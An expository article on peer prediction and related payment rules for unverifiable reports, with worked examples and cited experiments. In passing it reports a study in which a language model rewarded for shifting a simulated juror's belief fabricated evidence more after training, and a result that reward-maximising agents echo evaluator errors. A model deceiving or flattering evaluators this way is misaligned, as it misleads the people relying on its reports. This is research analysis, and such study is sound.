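# Rewarding honest explanations that the judge cannot check: peer prediction and related mechanisms

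## The problem of paying for explanations that cannot be checked

Peer prediction and related mechanisms are rules for paying for advice that the payer cannot check. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) gives the example of a firm that hires a consultant to say whether a new product will make money in the long run. The consultant studies a test market and recommends launching the product because customers bought it a second time and the nearest rival cannot cut its price. The firm cannot yet test her recommendation, because the profits will take years to show, and it cannot test her reasons, because only she did the study. But it has to pay her now, and it wants a fee that gives her an incentive to do the study properly and report what it showed.

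Sometimes the truth is never revealed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review research on credence goods, the economists' term for services whose quality the buyer often cannot verify even after receiving and paying for them. Online courses in which students grade one another face a similar problem, as do AI companies that collect people's preferences to train language models. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives both as settings for peer prediction.

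The consultant's *signal* is what she privately concludes from the study, and nobody else can see it directly. Her *report* is what she tells the firm, honest or not, and it may be a label ("launch"), a probability or a text. The firm is the *judge*, which receives the report but cannot verify its content. The *ground truth* is whether the product makes money.

Most of the theory also assumes a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities for the possible states of the world and for the signals that each state produces. Suppose the firm and the consultant both expect half of all such products to make money, and both know that a study like hers comes out favourable for 70% of the products that will make money and 30% of those that will not. By Bayes' rule, a favourable result raises the consultant's probability that the product will make money from 50% to 70%, since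 (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. The firm would reach the same number if it could see the signal. A common prior is a strong assumption, because two people from different trades seldom start with the same probabilities.

Suppose the firm hires a second consultant and bases each consultant's fee on both reports. Whether honesty pays for one of them then depends on what the other does. In a *truthful equilibrium*, neither gains by lying as long as the other is honest. The two might still do just as well if both ignored their studies.

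### Honest, informative, faithful, correct

A judge who asks for reasons may want several things from them. An explanation is honest if the speaker believes it, and informative if it should change what the judge thinks about the question. It is faithful if it states the reasons that really produced the answer. It is correct if what it says about the matter, here the product and its market, is true. Any one of these can hold while the other three fail:

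- Honest: the consultant says, and believes, that strong repeat sales convinced her. In fact she misread the sales figures, and what moved her was a liking for the founder. She likes every founder, so her "launch" tells the firm nothing, and the product fails.
- Informative: a consultant who secretly works for a rival sees that the product will fail, says "launch" and makes up the reasons. She does this every time, so a firm that knew her habit could do the opposite and profit from her advice.
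- Faithful: a faulty forecasting program prints "launch, because the product code ends in 7", and that is indeed the rule it applied. The program has no beliefs to be honest about, the code has no bearing on the market, and the product fails.
- Correct: a consultant who expects failure predicts success, to please the directors, and copies her reason from the firm's own brochure. She would have copied it whatever she had found. The product succeeds, for the reason in the brochure.

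AI researchers have worked hardest to distinguish honesty from correctness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is the one the speaker thinks most probable. A badly informed speaker can always give an honest answer, but often not a truthful one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a language model's honesty by comparing its statement with its belief, and its accuracy by comparing that belief with the ground truth.

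*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) rejects the view that a statement is honest whenever the speaker believes it. In a case the paper borrows, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. The paper counts the reply as dishonest because it gives John a reason to distrust her. For payment rules, defining honesty as belief is often good enough, because the judge can ask for a definite answer. If John had insisted on a yes or a no, Mary would have had to lie outright or admit that she had seen Valentino. The definition's weakness is more serious for free-text explanations, because every sentence can be honest while the explanation leaves out the fact that matters most.

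An explanation's faithfulness is separate from its persuasiveness and from the correctness of the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of how it got there, or a convincing account that hides what actually led to its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) observes that the reasoning a model writes out may be a valid proof without being the computation that produced the answer.

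### Flat fees and fees for approval

Under a flat fee, the consultant earns the same for a month in the test market as for an afternoon's guess. She has no incentive to lie, but she also has no incentive to find anything out. Writing down her reasons takes even more time. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, argue that people need an incentive to do this work, and that the reasons are useful because two forecasters who both say 70% may have drawn on the same source, which a reader would see from their reasons but not from the numbers alone.

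A bonus for a successful launch does not strengthen the consultant's incentive to learn if it depends only on how the product does, because the consultant does not control the market. According to Xia, that incentive comes from the difference between what the consultant is paid for one report and for another in the same state of the world. Any part of the fee that does not depend on the report cancels out of that difference.

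So the fee has to depend on the report, and the easiest way to do this is to pay more when the firm finds the explanation convincing. But then the consultant earns the most by reporting whatever the firm will believe, which means praising the product if the directors already like it.

A judge's approval would reveal very little about the truth, on the evidence of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The questions were so hard that a separate group got only 47% right, about what guessing would give. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a language model that had always argued for the truth persuaded them 67% of the time, and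 one that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the model that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Clients who never learn how the advice turned out are like the participants without feedback.

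Those advisers argued as instructed, and nobody rewarded them for results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) added such a reward. The researchers took records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913, gave a language model the evidence and the role of prosecutor, and had a second model play the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's belief in guilt. When the juror began with only a 10% belief in guilt, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Sound logical arguments also went with larger shifts in belief, so the reward did not distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. Training also made the models worse at recognising fabricated claims when the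 researchers asked about them directly, so it harmed their judgement as well as their candour. These were small models facing an artificial juror, and a human jury might catch more.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the point. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward gives the answer the evaluator believes instead of its own. If the evaluator would make mistakes only on cases outside the training set, the feedback contains no mistakes, but training that selects agents only by how well they perform may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. A better rule has to tie the reward to something other than the evaluator's opinion.

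### The log score

If the firm can wait until the product has made or lost money, it can pay the consultant for a probability and settle the fee afterwards, but some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the fee is proportional to the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes the product has a 70% chance of making money, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the maximum fee from an honest report and 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 from claiming certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows the same flaw with a weather forecaster. Basing the fee on the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive to exaggerate.

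The *log score* of a report is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened: ln *x* if the product makes money and ln(1 − *x*) if it does not, where *x* is the reported probability of profit. With a true belief *p*, the consultant expects *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*). For *p* = 0.7 the numbers are these:

| Reported probability of profit | Score if it makes money | Score if it does not | Expected score |
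|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −1.389 |

If she raises her report from 70% to 90%, her score rises a little in the likely case but falls much more in the unlikely one. The slope of the expected score is *p*/*x* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which is zero only at *x* = *p*, so only the honest report maximizes her expected score, whatever she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper; *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) cites a 1952 paper by Good for the log score. The expected loss from overstating, 0.154 here, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

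The negative numbers are harmless, because the firm can multiply the score by any positive amount and add a constant without changing which report is best for the consultant. Suppose it pays $10,000 plus $5,000 times the score. The consultant then expects about $6,950 for an honest 70% and about $6,180 for 90%. If she skips the study and reports the prior of 50%, she expects about $6,530. The study is worth about $410 to her, and she will not do it if it costs more than that. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, stress that a proper rule makes honesty the best policy for someone who has a belief, but may pay too little to make forming one worthwhile.

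They also show that an adviser who dislikes risk may misreport. Under the quadratic score, another well-known proper rule, their analyst believes 75% and expects a score of 81.25 from saying so, but would get only 43.75 in the bad outcome. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, so a sufficiently cautious analyst reports that instead. The log score is even harsher at the extremes, since it gives an infinite penalty for a report of zero on something that then happens.

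Proper scoring rules cannot produce a score without an outcome that both sides can observe, even when they score texts. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores students' reviews of each other's homework against the instructor's review, which serves as the ground truth. A language model splits the instructor's review into points and checks whether the student agrees, disagrees or is silent on each. A proper scoring rule then turns the comparison into a score.

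The firm can still reward knowledge when the outcome it pays on is noisy, but the noisier the outcome, the larger the bonus must be. Xia lets the firm pay on early sales figures, which are only loosely related to long-run profit. Suppose early sales are right about long-run profit 70% of the time, and the firm pays a bonus whenever they agree with the report. A consultant who knows the truth collects the bonus with probability 0.7, and one who is guessing collects it with probability 0.5, so knowing the truth raises the expected payment by a fifth of the bonus. If early sales are right only 51% of the time, the gain is a hundredth of the bonus, and the firm must offer a bonus twenty times as large to create the same incentive.

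### What a judge can do without the truth

A judge can check some explanations completely, and those need no special payment rule. The clearest case is a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify step by step. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A judge can safely pay for any proof the checker accepts, because flattery has no effect on the checker. It doesn't matter whether the system was honest or whether the proof reflects how it found the answer. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

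No one can check the consultant's page of reasons, so mechanisms for cases like hers use one of three substitutes for a checker. The firm can compare her report with that of a *peer*, another agent with a signal about the same product, and pay her according to how well one report predicts the other. It can base her fee on what a later judge believes after seeing more evidence than the firm has now. Or it can hire an opponent who earns money by finding faults in her reasons.

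## Scoring one report by how well it predicts another

If the firm hires two consultants, it could pay both when their recommendations agree, but that works badly when one answer is much more likely than the other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer who earns money for agreeing will keep quiet about the problem, even though other buyers would most like to hear about it.

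Miller and colleagues turn each buyer's report into a forecast of what a peer will report, and pay the buyer according to how good that forecast is. They call this the peer-prediction method.

### The peer-prediction method

Several reviewers try the same item, whose quality is fixed but hidden. Each forms an impression, which is her signal. Once the item's quality is given, one reviewer's mistakes are independent of another's. Everyone, including whoever runs the mechanism, knows how common good items are and how often impressions are right. The method then has four steps:

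1. Each reviewer privately reports her impression.
2. The mechanism picks another reviewer as her peer.
3. It treats her report as true and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the peer is to give each possible report.
4. It looks up what the peer reported and pays her the log score of that forecast.

The peer's report takes the place of the real outcome. It is available at once, and nobody has to know whether it is correct.

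Suppose half of all items are good and each impression is right 80% of the time. A reviewer tries an item and finds it good, which raises her probability that it is good from 50% to 80%. Her peer will report "good" if the item is good and the peer is right, or if the item is bad and the peer is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The mechanism turns a report of "good" into a forecast of 68% "good" and 32% "bad", and a report of "bad" into the reverse.

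| Her report | Score if the peer reports "good" (68%) | Score if the peer reports "bad" (32%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (honest) | ln 0.68 = −0.386 | ln 0.32 = −1.139 | −0.627 |
| "Bad" (a lie) | ln 0.32 = −1.139 | ln 0.68 = −0.386 | −0.898 |

An honest report scores 0.271 higher on average, and a reviewer with a bad impression faces the same numbers with "good" and "bad" swapped. A reviewer with a good impression believes that her peer will report "good" with probability 68%, and the mechanism submits that forecast for her only if she reports honestly. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but she has to believe that her peer is honest, because the 68% is the chance that the peer had a good impression, while her payment depends on what the peer reports. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, but honesty isn't the best policy regardless of what the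 others do. It is also an equilibrium for all reviewers to write "good" without trying the item.

Because good and bad items are equally common in this example, the method pays the same for agreeing on "good" as for agreeing on "bad", and a plain reward for agreement would work just as well. If 90% of items are good instead, a reviewer with a bad impression still thinks the item is probably good, and she expects only a 38% chance that her peer will report "bad". If she were paid for agreeing, she would report "good". Peer prediction turns an honest "bad" into a forecast of 38% "bad" and a false "good" into a forecast of 22% "bad". Her expected score is −0.666 if she reports honestly and −0.739 if she doesn't. Honesty scores higher even though she will probably disagree with her peer, because the forecast already accounts for that likely disagreement.

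A website can present such payments as a short price list. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of a plumber whose customers rate his work. Each customer is paid only if her rating matches another customer's. A matching positive rating earns $1.54, and a matching negative one earns $2.62 because negative ratings are rarer. A satisfied customer thinks there is an 87% chance that another customer was satisfied too, so she expects to earn $1.34 by rating honestly and $0.34 by lying. A dissatisfied customer thinks there is a 61% chance that another customer was dissatisfied too, so she expects to earn $1.60 by rating honestly and $0.60 by lying.

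### Stochastic relevance and the cost of effort

The method works only if different impressions lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this condition *stochastic relevance*. For any two signals a reviewer might have, at least one of the peer's possible signals must differ in probability between them. In the example, the peer has a 68% chance of a good impression if the reviewer's is good and a 32% chance if it is bad. If impressions were coin flips, both figures would be 50% and both reports would earn the same.

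The condition can also fail even when impressions are accurate. If everyone already knows that an item is good, the peer will find it good 80% of the time whatever the reviewer found, because their impressions differ only through independent mistakes.

Miller and colleagues prove that almost any choice of prior and accuracy satisfies the condition. But a design that barely satisfies it creates very weak incentives. If impressions are right 60% of the time instead of 80%, the peer agrees with probability 52%, and an honest report scores 0.0032 more than a lie instead of 0.271 more. The payments would have to be about 85 times larger to create the same incentive.

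A designer can also break the condition by accident. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had AI models devise ways to discourage the manipulation of university grades. One attempted peer-prediction scheme scored each grader against a statistic that was by construction independent of the grader's own signal. A grader who gave everyone the same grade would have done at least as well as an honest one, and the project's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

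The payments also have to cover the work of trying the item. In the 80% example, a reviewer who reports without trying it has no idea what her peer will report, and her expected score is −0.763. Trying the item and reporting honestly raises her expected score by 0.136. If trying it takes $5 worth of her time, a rate of $40 per point is just enough, because it raises her expected payment by $5.43. Adding $46 to every payment ensures that nobody owes money. She then gets $30.57 if the reports match and $0.42 if they do not, and an honest reviewer averages about $21. Miller and colleagues point out that a higher rate can also outweigh a conflict of interest, such as friendship with the owner of a restaurant under review, if the judge has some idea of how much the friendship is worth.

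With three or more reviewers, the payments can add up to zero. The mechanism charges each reviewer another reviewer's score, choosing one that her own report does not affect. But if all reviewers are equally good, each expects to earn nothing, so they need some other reason to take part.

### What the mechanism has to know

The mechanism needs the share of good items and the accuracy of impressions to turn a report into a forecast, and the reviewers have to agree with both figures. Suppose it uses a figure of 50% good items, while a reviewer believes that 90% are good. After a bad impression, she expects her peer to report "bad" with probability 38%, but the mechanism turns her honest "bad" into a forecast of 68%. She expects a score of −0.850 from honesty and −0.676 from lying, so she lies even though she trusts her peer completely. She does so because the forecast overstates how far one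 bad impression has moved her.

Past ratings can supply the figures the scoring needs. Miller and colleagues suggest sorting products by the share of users who rate them highly, and they illustrate this with nine types, from 10% to 90%. Under their assumptions about how common each type is, one favourable report raises the predicted chance that the next will be favourable from 50% to 59%. Something new has no such record, for example the first round of proposals to a research programme on a subject that has attracted few proposals before. For these cases, Miller and colleagues propose also asking reviewers for their prior expectations, preferably before they read anything, because a first impression can change what people think they expected without their noticing.

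An economist on a mixed review panel may also have a good idea of how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, she can sometimes gain by reporting one closer to theirs. Miller and colleagues would ask her to rate the proposal separately from the standpoint of each discipline, so that she can report what she knows about the others' views separately from her own.

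Another difficulty is that a report usually contains less than the reviewer observed. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) point out in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* that the theory normally assumes the two are equally detailed, although people often have to give an answer coarser than what they know. Miller and colleagues constructed payments that make reviewers choose the right rating on a coarse scale, but only for products of two types, and left the general case open.

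In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) raise the most basic objection to the method. It requires reviewers to start from the same beliefs and to revise them in the same way after the same observation, and Faltings et al. know of no setting where the second requirement is reasonable. Two people who have the same bad meal may draw quite different conclusions about the restaurant, depending on how much each trusts her own palate.

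### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, in which each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how many people will give each answer. The respondents must still have a common prior, but whoever runs the mechanism does not need to know it, because the mechanism scores answers against the respondents' predictions.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use the mechanism as a training reward for language models, give the score as the sum of two parts:

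- The *information score* is ln(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share of respondents who gave the same answer as she did, and *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. It is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted.
- The *prediction score* compares her own prediction with the actual shares. For each possible answer, the mechanism takes the logarithm of her predicted share divided by the actual share, multiplies it by the actual share, and adds up the results. The total is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

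Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax return, and asks them to predict the share of respondents who will give each answer. 30% answer yes, and the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 20%, so each person who answered yes gets an information score of ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.41. The other 70% answer no, and the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 78%, so they each get ln(0.70/0.78) = −0.11. "Yes" scores higher, even though it is the minority answer, because it is *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than respondents predicted. Rewarding popular answers would have encouraged people who had exaggerated to answer no.

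Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use the tax question to explain why people should expect their true answer to be "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predict. People who have exaggerated give higher estimates of how common exaggeration is than people who have not, and both groups know this. An exaggerator therefore expects the average prediction for "yes" to be lower than her own. Since her own prediction is her best guess at the actual share of "yes" answers, she expects the average prediction to be too low. Someone who has never exaggerated can reason in the same way about "no", and neither of them has to believe that she is in the majority.

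The argument depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and psychologists have good evidence that they do. In a 1977 experiment that Weaver and Prelec describe, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than students who were unwilling. Researchers called this the false consensus effect and at first regarded it as an egocentric mistake. Robyn Dawes later argued that it is rational, since a person's own answer is a sample of one from the population.

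Reviewers can play the same game. Suppose a very large number of them try a good item and, as before, half of all items are good and impressions are right 80% of the time. Then 80% of reviewers report "good" and 20% report "bad", and each reviewer predicts that 68% will give the same report as their own.

| Report | Share of reviewers | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
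|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 80% | 58.5% | +0.313 | −0.036 | +0.277 |
| "Bad" | 20% | 37.2% | −0.621 | −0.488 | −1.109 |

If both parts have equal weight, as they do here, the group's scores add up to zero. The reviewers who honestly reported "bad" lose a good deal through bad luck. When they answered, each thought the item had an 80% chance of being bad, in which case "bad" would have earned the +0.313. Each therefore expected an information score of +0.126 from honesty and −0.434 from lying.

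Prelec's theorem requires so many respondents that no single one has a noticeable effect on the totals. In a group of three, a reviewer's own answer makes up a third of the total, so she can make an answer more common by giving it. Weaver and Prelec avoided this problem in their experiments by scoring people against the answers of earlier participants. The theorem also implies that people with the same opinion make the same predictions, but Weaver and Prelec concede that in practice such people's predictions vary considerably.

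### Small groups and surveys without predictions

The *Robust Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published in 2012, works with as few as three people. It still asks each person for an answer and a prediction. To score the first reviewer's answer, the mechanism takes the second reviewer's prediction and moves it up if the first reported "good" or down if she reported "bad". The size of the move is the prediction's distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The mechanism then scores the adjusted prediction against the third reviewer's answer, using the quadratic score.

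Suppose the second reviewer predicted 68% "good". The forecast becomes 100% if the first reviewer reports "good" and 36% if she reports "bad". If she had a good impression and knew that the second reviewer had one too, she would expect a 76% chance that the third reports "good", closer to 100% than to 36%. If she had a bad impression, the two impressions would cancel out and she would expect a 50% chance, closer to 36%. Under the quadratic score, the forecast closer to her belief has the higher expected score, so she should be honest in either case. The same is true if the second reviewer predicted 32%, so she doesn't need to see the prediction. Mytsyk and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers. Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings extended it to more answers in 2013.

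The *Peer Truth Serum* of Faltings and colleagues requires no predictions. The mechanism publishes a running tally of past reports and pays a respondent only if her report matches a peer's, with a larger payment for reports that are rare in the tally. In the simplest version, the payment is one divided by the report's share of the tally. If 90% of items are good and impressions are right 80% of the time, 74% of honest reports are "good" and 26% are "bad", so a match on "good" pays 1.35 and a match on "bad" pays 3.85. A respondent with a bad impression has a 38% chance of a match if she reports "bad" and a 62% chance if she reports "good". Her expected payment is therefore 1.48 if she reports honestly and 0.83 if she lies.

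This works as long as an observation raises a reviewer's probability for the matching report by a larger factor than for any other report. Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs *self-predicting*. Reviewers may revise their beliefs by different amounts, and whoever runs the mechanism doesn't need to know those amounts, which answers the objection to the original method.

In exchange, the tally has to be close to what the reviewers believed before they tried the item. If it stood at 50% for each report, both kinds of match would pay the same, and the reviewer with the bad impression would report "good". A tally may be that far off if it contains few reports or if it is old and conditions have suddenly changed. Faltings and colleagues give the example of pollution readings after a fire fills the air with smoke. Early on, before the mechanism knows the common prior, they can show good behaviour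 only under additional restrictions.

### Experiments with human respondents

To find out whether such payments make people more honest, researchers need questions that let them detect lies. Weaver and Prelec asked people which items they recognised from a list of names and terms in fields such as philosophy and the life sciences. A third of the items were made up. In the first experiment, 133 people went through 72 items. Some were told that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor would reward honesty, and that the third of participants with the highest scores would get $25 each. In the control group, a third of the participants, chosen at random, got the $25. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

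The second experiment, with 117 people and 60 items, tied the payment for each item directly to its information score and showed participants the result after every answer. It also raised the bonus for claiming to recognise an item to 25 cents. The percentages are the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

| Experiment | Control | Control, with bonus for claims | Truth Serum | Truth Serum, with bonus for claims |
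|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The Truth Serum removed nearly all of the exaggeration that the bonus had produced. It also reduced false claims among people who had no financial reason to make them, perhaps because they took more care, since in the first experiment they spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire. Recognition of real items in that experiment was 57% with the Truth Serum and 58% in the control group, so people had not simply become more reluctant to claim anything.

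These participants had been told that honesty would pay, which might have made them more honest by itself. So Weaver and Prelec gave 27 other people the same kind of payments without explaining them or asking for honesty. Over the whole survey, this group claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for the second experiment's Truth Serum group. But their false claims became rarer over time, and in the last quarter of the survey they made significantly fewer than the control group. They seem to have learned from the payments. However, the group was small, and its payments were based on scores from the second experiment, whose participants had been told that honesty paid. The result therefore does not show that a group would become honest if none of its members had been told this.

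The method also did better than a signed oath to tell the truth. When each claim earned 15 cents, people who had taken the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, against 21% for those whose pay also depended on their scores. In another test, people voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US arts funder. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding Truth Serum payments to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%. That experiment had only 114 participants in four groups, so the close match with the binding vote may be partly luck.

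Some false claims persisted despite the payments, because paying people to be honest does not correct their sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the Truth Serum group claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because it looks so much like "interjection".

The first experiment also shows how much the scores depend on the honesty of the other respondents. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had received only the bonus for claims, although their pay did not depend on those scores. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored +0.23 on average and denying it scored +0.08. Exaggeration was more common than the group had predicted, so the formula would have rewarded it.

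*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a peer-prediction mechanism in an online game that the same participants played together repeatedly. The participants learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Weaver and Prelec's participants had filled in a questionnaire on their own, most of them after being told that honesty would pay, and had little opportunity to discover that other strategies might also pay.

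## Equilibria in which uninformative reports pay as well

Under the method of Miller and colleagues, reviewers who all write "good" without trying the items earn more than honest ones. In the example where half of all items are good and each impression is right 80% of the time, if everyone writes "good", the mechanism's 68% forecast of "good" always scores ln 0.68 = −0.386. Honest reviewers average −0.627 because they sometimes disagree. At the rate of pay worked out earlier, the lazy reviewers get $30.57 per item, while the honest ones average about $21 and have to try the items.

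When every reviewer writes "good" regardless of what she finds, a reviewer who tries the item, finds it bad and says so scores ln 0.32 = −1.139, because her peer still writes "good". No reviewer gains by being the only one to change, so this is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which each reviewer ignores her own signal.

Reviewers could also swap the labels, writing "bad" for every good impression and "good" for every bad one. A reviewer with a good impression then expects her peer to write "bad" with probability 68%, so she scores −0.627 by swapping and −0.898 by being honest. When everyone swaps, reviewers score the same as when everyone is honest, but readers who take the labels at face value are misled. Swapping remains an equilibrium if good items are somewhat more common than bad ones, for example 60% of the total, but not if they are far more common. If 90% of items are good and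 the other reviewers swap, a reviewer with a bad impression scores −0.775 by writing "bad" and −1.036 by swapping too.

In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) call uninformative equilibria the field's Achilles heel and cite two results on how hard they are to avoid. Waggoner and Chen proved that every peer-prediction mechanism has an uninformative equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings proved that with two agents, one item and two labels, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty, at least if agents report nothing but their signals. Experiments have given mixed results on how much this matters in practice. Players in Gao and colleagues' repeated game found such equilibria, but participants in a 2014 study by Faltings and others did not, perhaps because they would have struggled to settle on one of the many possible answers.

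### Subtracting the agreement that needs no signal

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to stop paying for empty agreement, by using several similar items at once. In the version that Shnayder and colleagues describe, two reviewers and three items are enough:

1. Both reviewers report on item B, and each gains a point if they agree.
2. The mechanism compares the first reviewer's report on item A with the second reviewer's report on item C, and each loses a point if those two reports agree.

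Each reviewer sees the items in her own random order and doesn't know which one will earn the bonus. Reports on different items share no information, so the deduction measures how often two reviewers would agree without looking at the items. Honest reviewers agree on a shared item 68% of the time and across items 50% of the time, so they expect 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Reviewers who always write "good" agree every time in both comparisons, so they get 1 − 1 = 0. If they instead write "good" at random 70% of the time, they agree with probability 58% in both comparisons and also expect 0.

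The rule also works when one label is much more common than the other, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know how common. Suppose 90% of items are good, so that 26% of honest reports are "bad". If a reviewer with a bad impression writes "bad", she has a 38% chance of matching her peer's report on the same item and a 26% chance of matching a report on another item, a net gain of 12 percentage points. If she writes "good", those chances are 62% and 74%, a net loss of 12 points.

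Everyone writing "good" is still an equilibrium. A reviewer whose peer always writes "good" earns zero on average whatever she reports, so she has no incentive to put effort into her review. But she no longer earns more in this equilibrium than she would if everyone were honest.

Shnayder and colleagues simplify the proof with a table they call the Delta matrix. Each entry is the probability that the reviewers receive a given pair of signals on the same item, minus the probability that they receive that pair on two different items. In the balanced example, each matching pair has an entry of 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 and each mismatched pair has 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. The expected payment is the sum of the entries for which the two reports match. When both reviewers are honest, the sum includes both positive entries and no negative ones, so it is as large as possible. Every row and column adds up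 to zero, so a reviewer who always gives the same report has an expected payment of zero.

### More than two labels

With three or more labels, the rule can reward people for reporting less than they know. Suppose two people label photographs as showing an ape, a monkey or a leopard, and they often confuse apes with monkeys. With some invented but plausible probabilities, the Delta matrix is:

| | Peer sees an ape | Peer sees a monkey | Peer sees a leopard |
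|---|---|---|---|
| She sees an ape | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| She sees a monkey | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| She sees a leopard | −0.07 | −0.07 | +0.14 |

Honest labellers earn 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.26. If both also write "monkey" for every ape, they add the two +0.01 entries and earn 0.28.

Grades cause the same trouble for Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which requires that when one grader gives a grade, the next becomes less likely to give any other grade. A grader who gives an essay two out of five has reason to expect a one, a two or a three from the next grader. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 assessments that students on 17 online courses made of each other's work, covering 104 questions. The rule's condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

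Shnayder and colleagues instead propose the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, which counts two reports as agreeing whenever their entry in the Delta matrix is positive. "Ape" and "monkey" now count as agreement, and honest labellers earn the sum of the positive entries, 0.28. No strategy earns more, and a labeller who ignores the photographs still earns zero.

But writing "monkey" for every ape also earns 0.28, so the labellers have no incentive to distinguish the two. Shnayder and colleagues prove that when a table has this pattern, no scoring table of this kind can make honesty strictly the best strategy, even if the designer knows every number in the first table. About half of the course questions had no grades that were indistinguishable in this way.

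The designer has to know which pairs of labels have positive entries or, with enough items, estimate this from the reports. Reports on each half of the items are used to estimate the signs for the other half. Agents gain little by distorting the estimate, because the signs that honest reports produce already allow the highest possible payment. The guarantee is then only approximate, and the number of items needed in Shnayder and colleagues' bound grows with the cube of the number of labels.

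### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, found the principle behind these rules. They would pay each agent the *mutual information* between her report and a peer's, which is how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the average of ln[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))], where *x* is her report and *y* is the peer's. In the balanced example, the ratio is 0.34/0.25 = 1.36 for a matching pair and 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 for a mismatched one, so honest reviewers earn

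0.68 × ln 1.36 + 0.32 × ln 0.64 ≈ 0.066 nats.

This is also the difference between the original method's honest score of −0.627 and ln 0.5 = −0.693, the score for forecasting the peer's honest report without any impression. When everyone writes "good", the peer's report is already certain, so the mutual information is zero. The original method still gives a high score in that case because it computes its forecasts as if the peer were honest.

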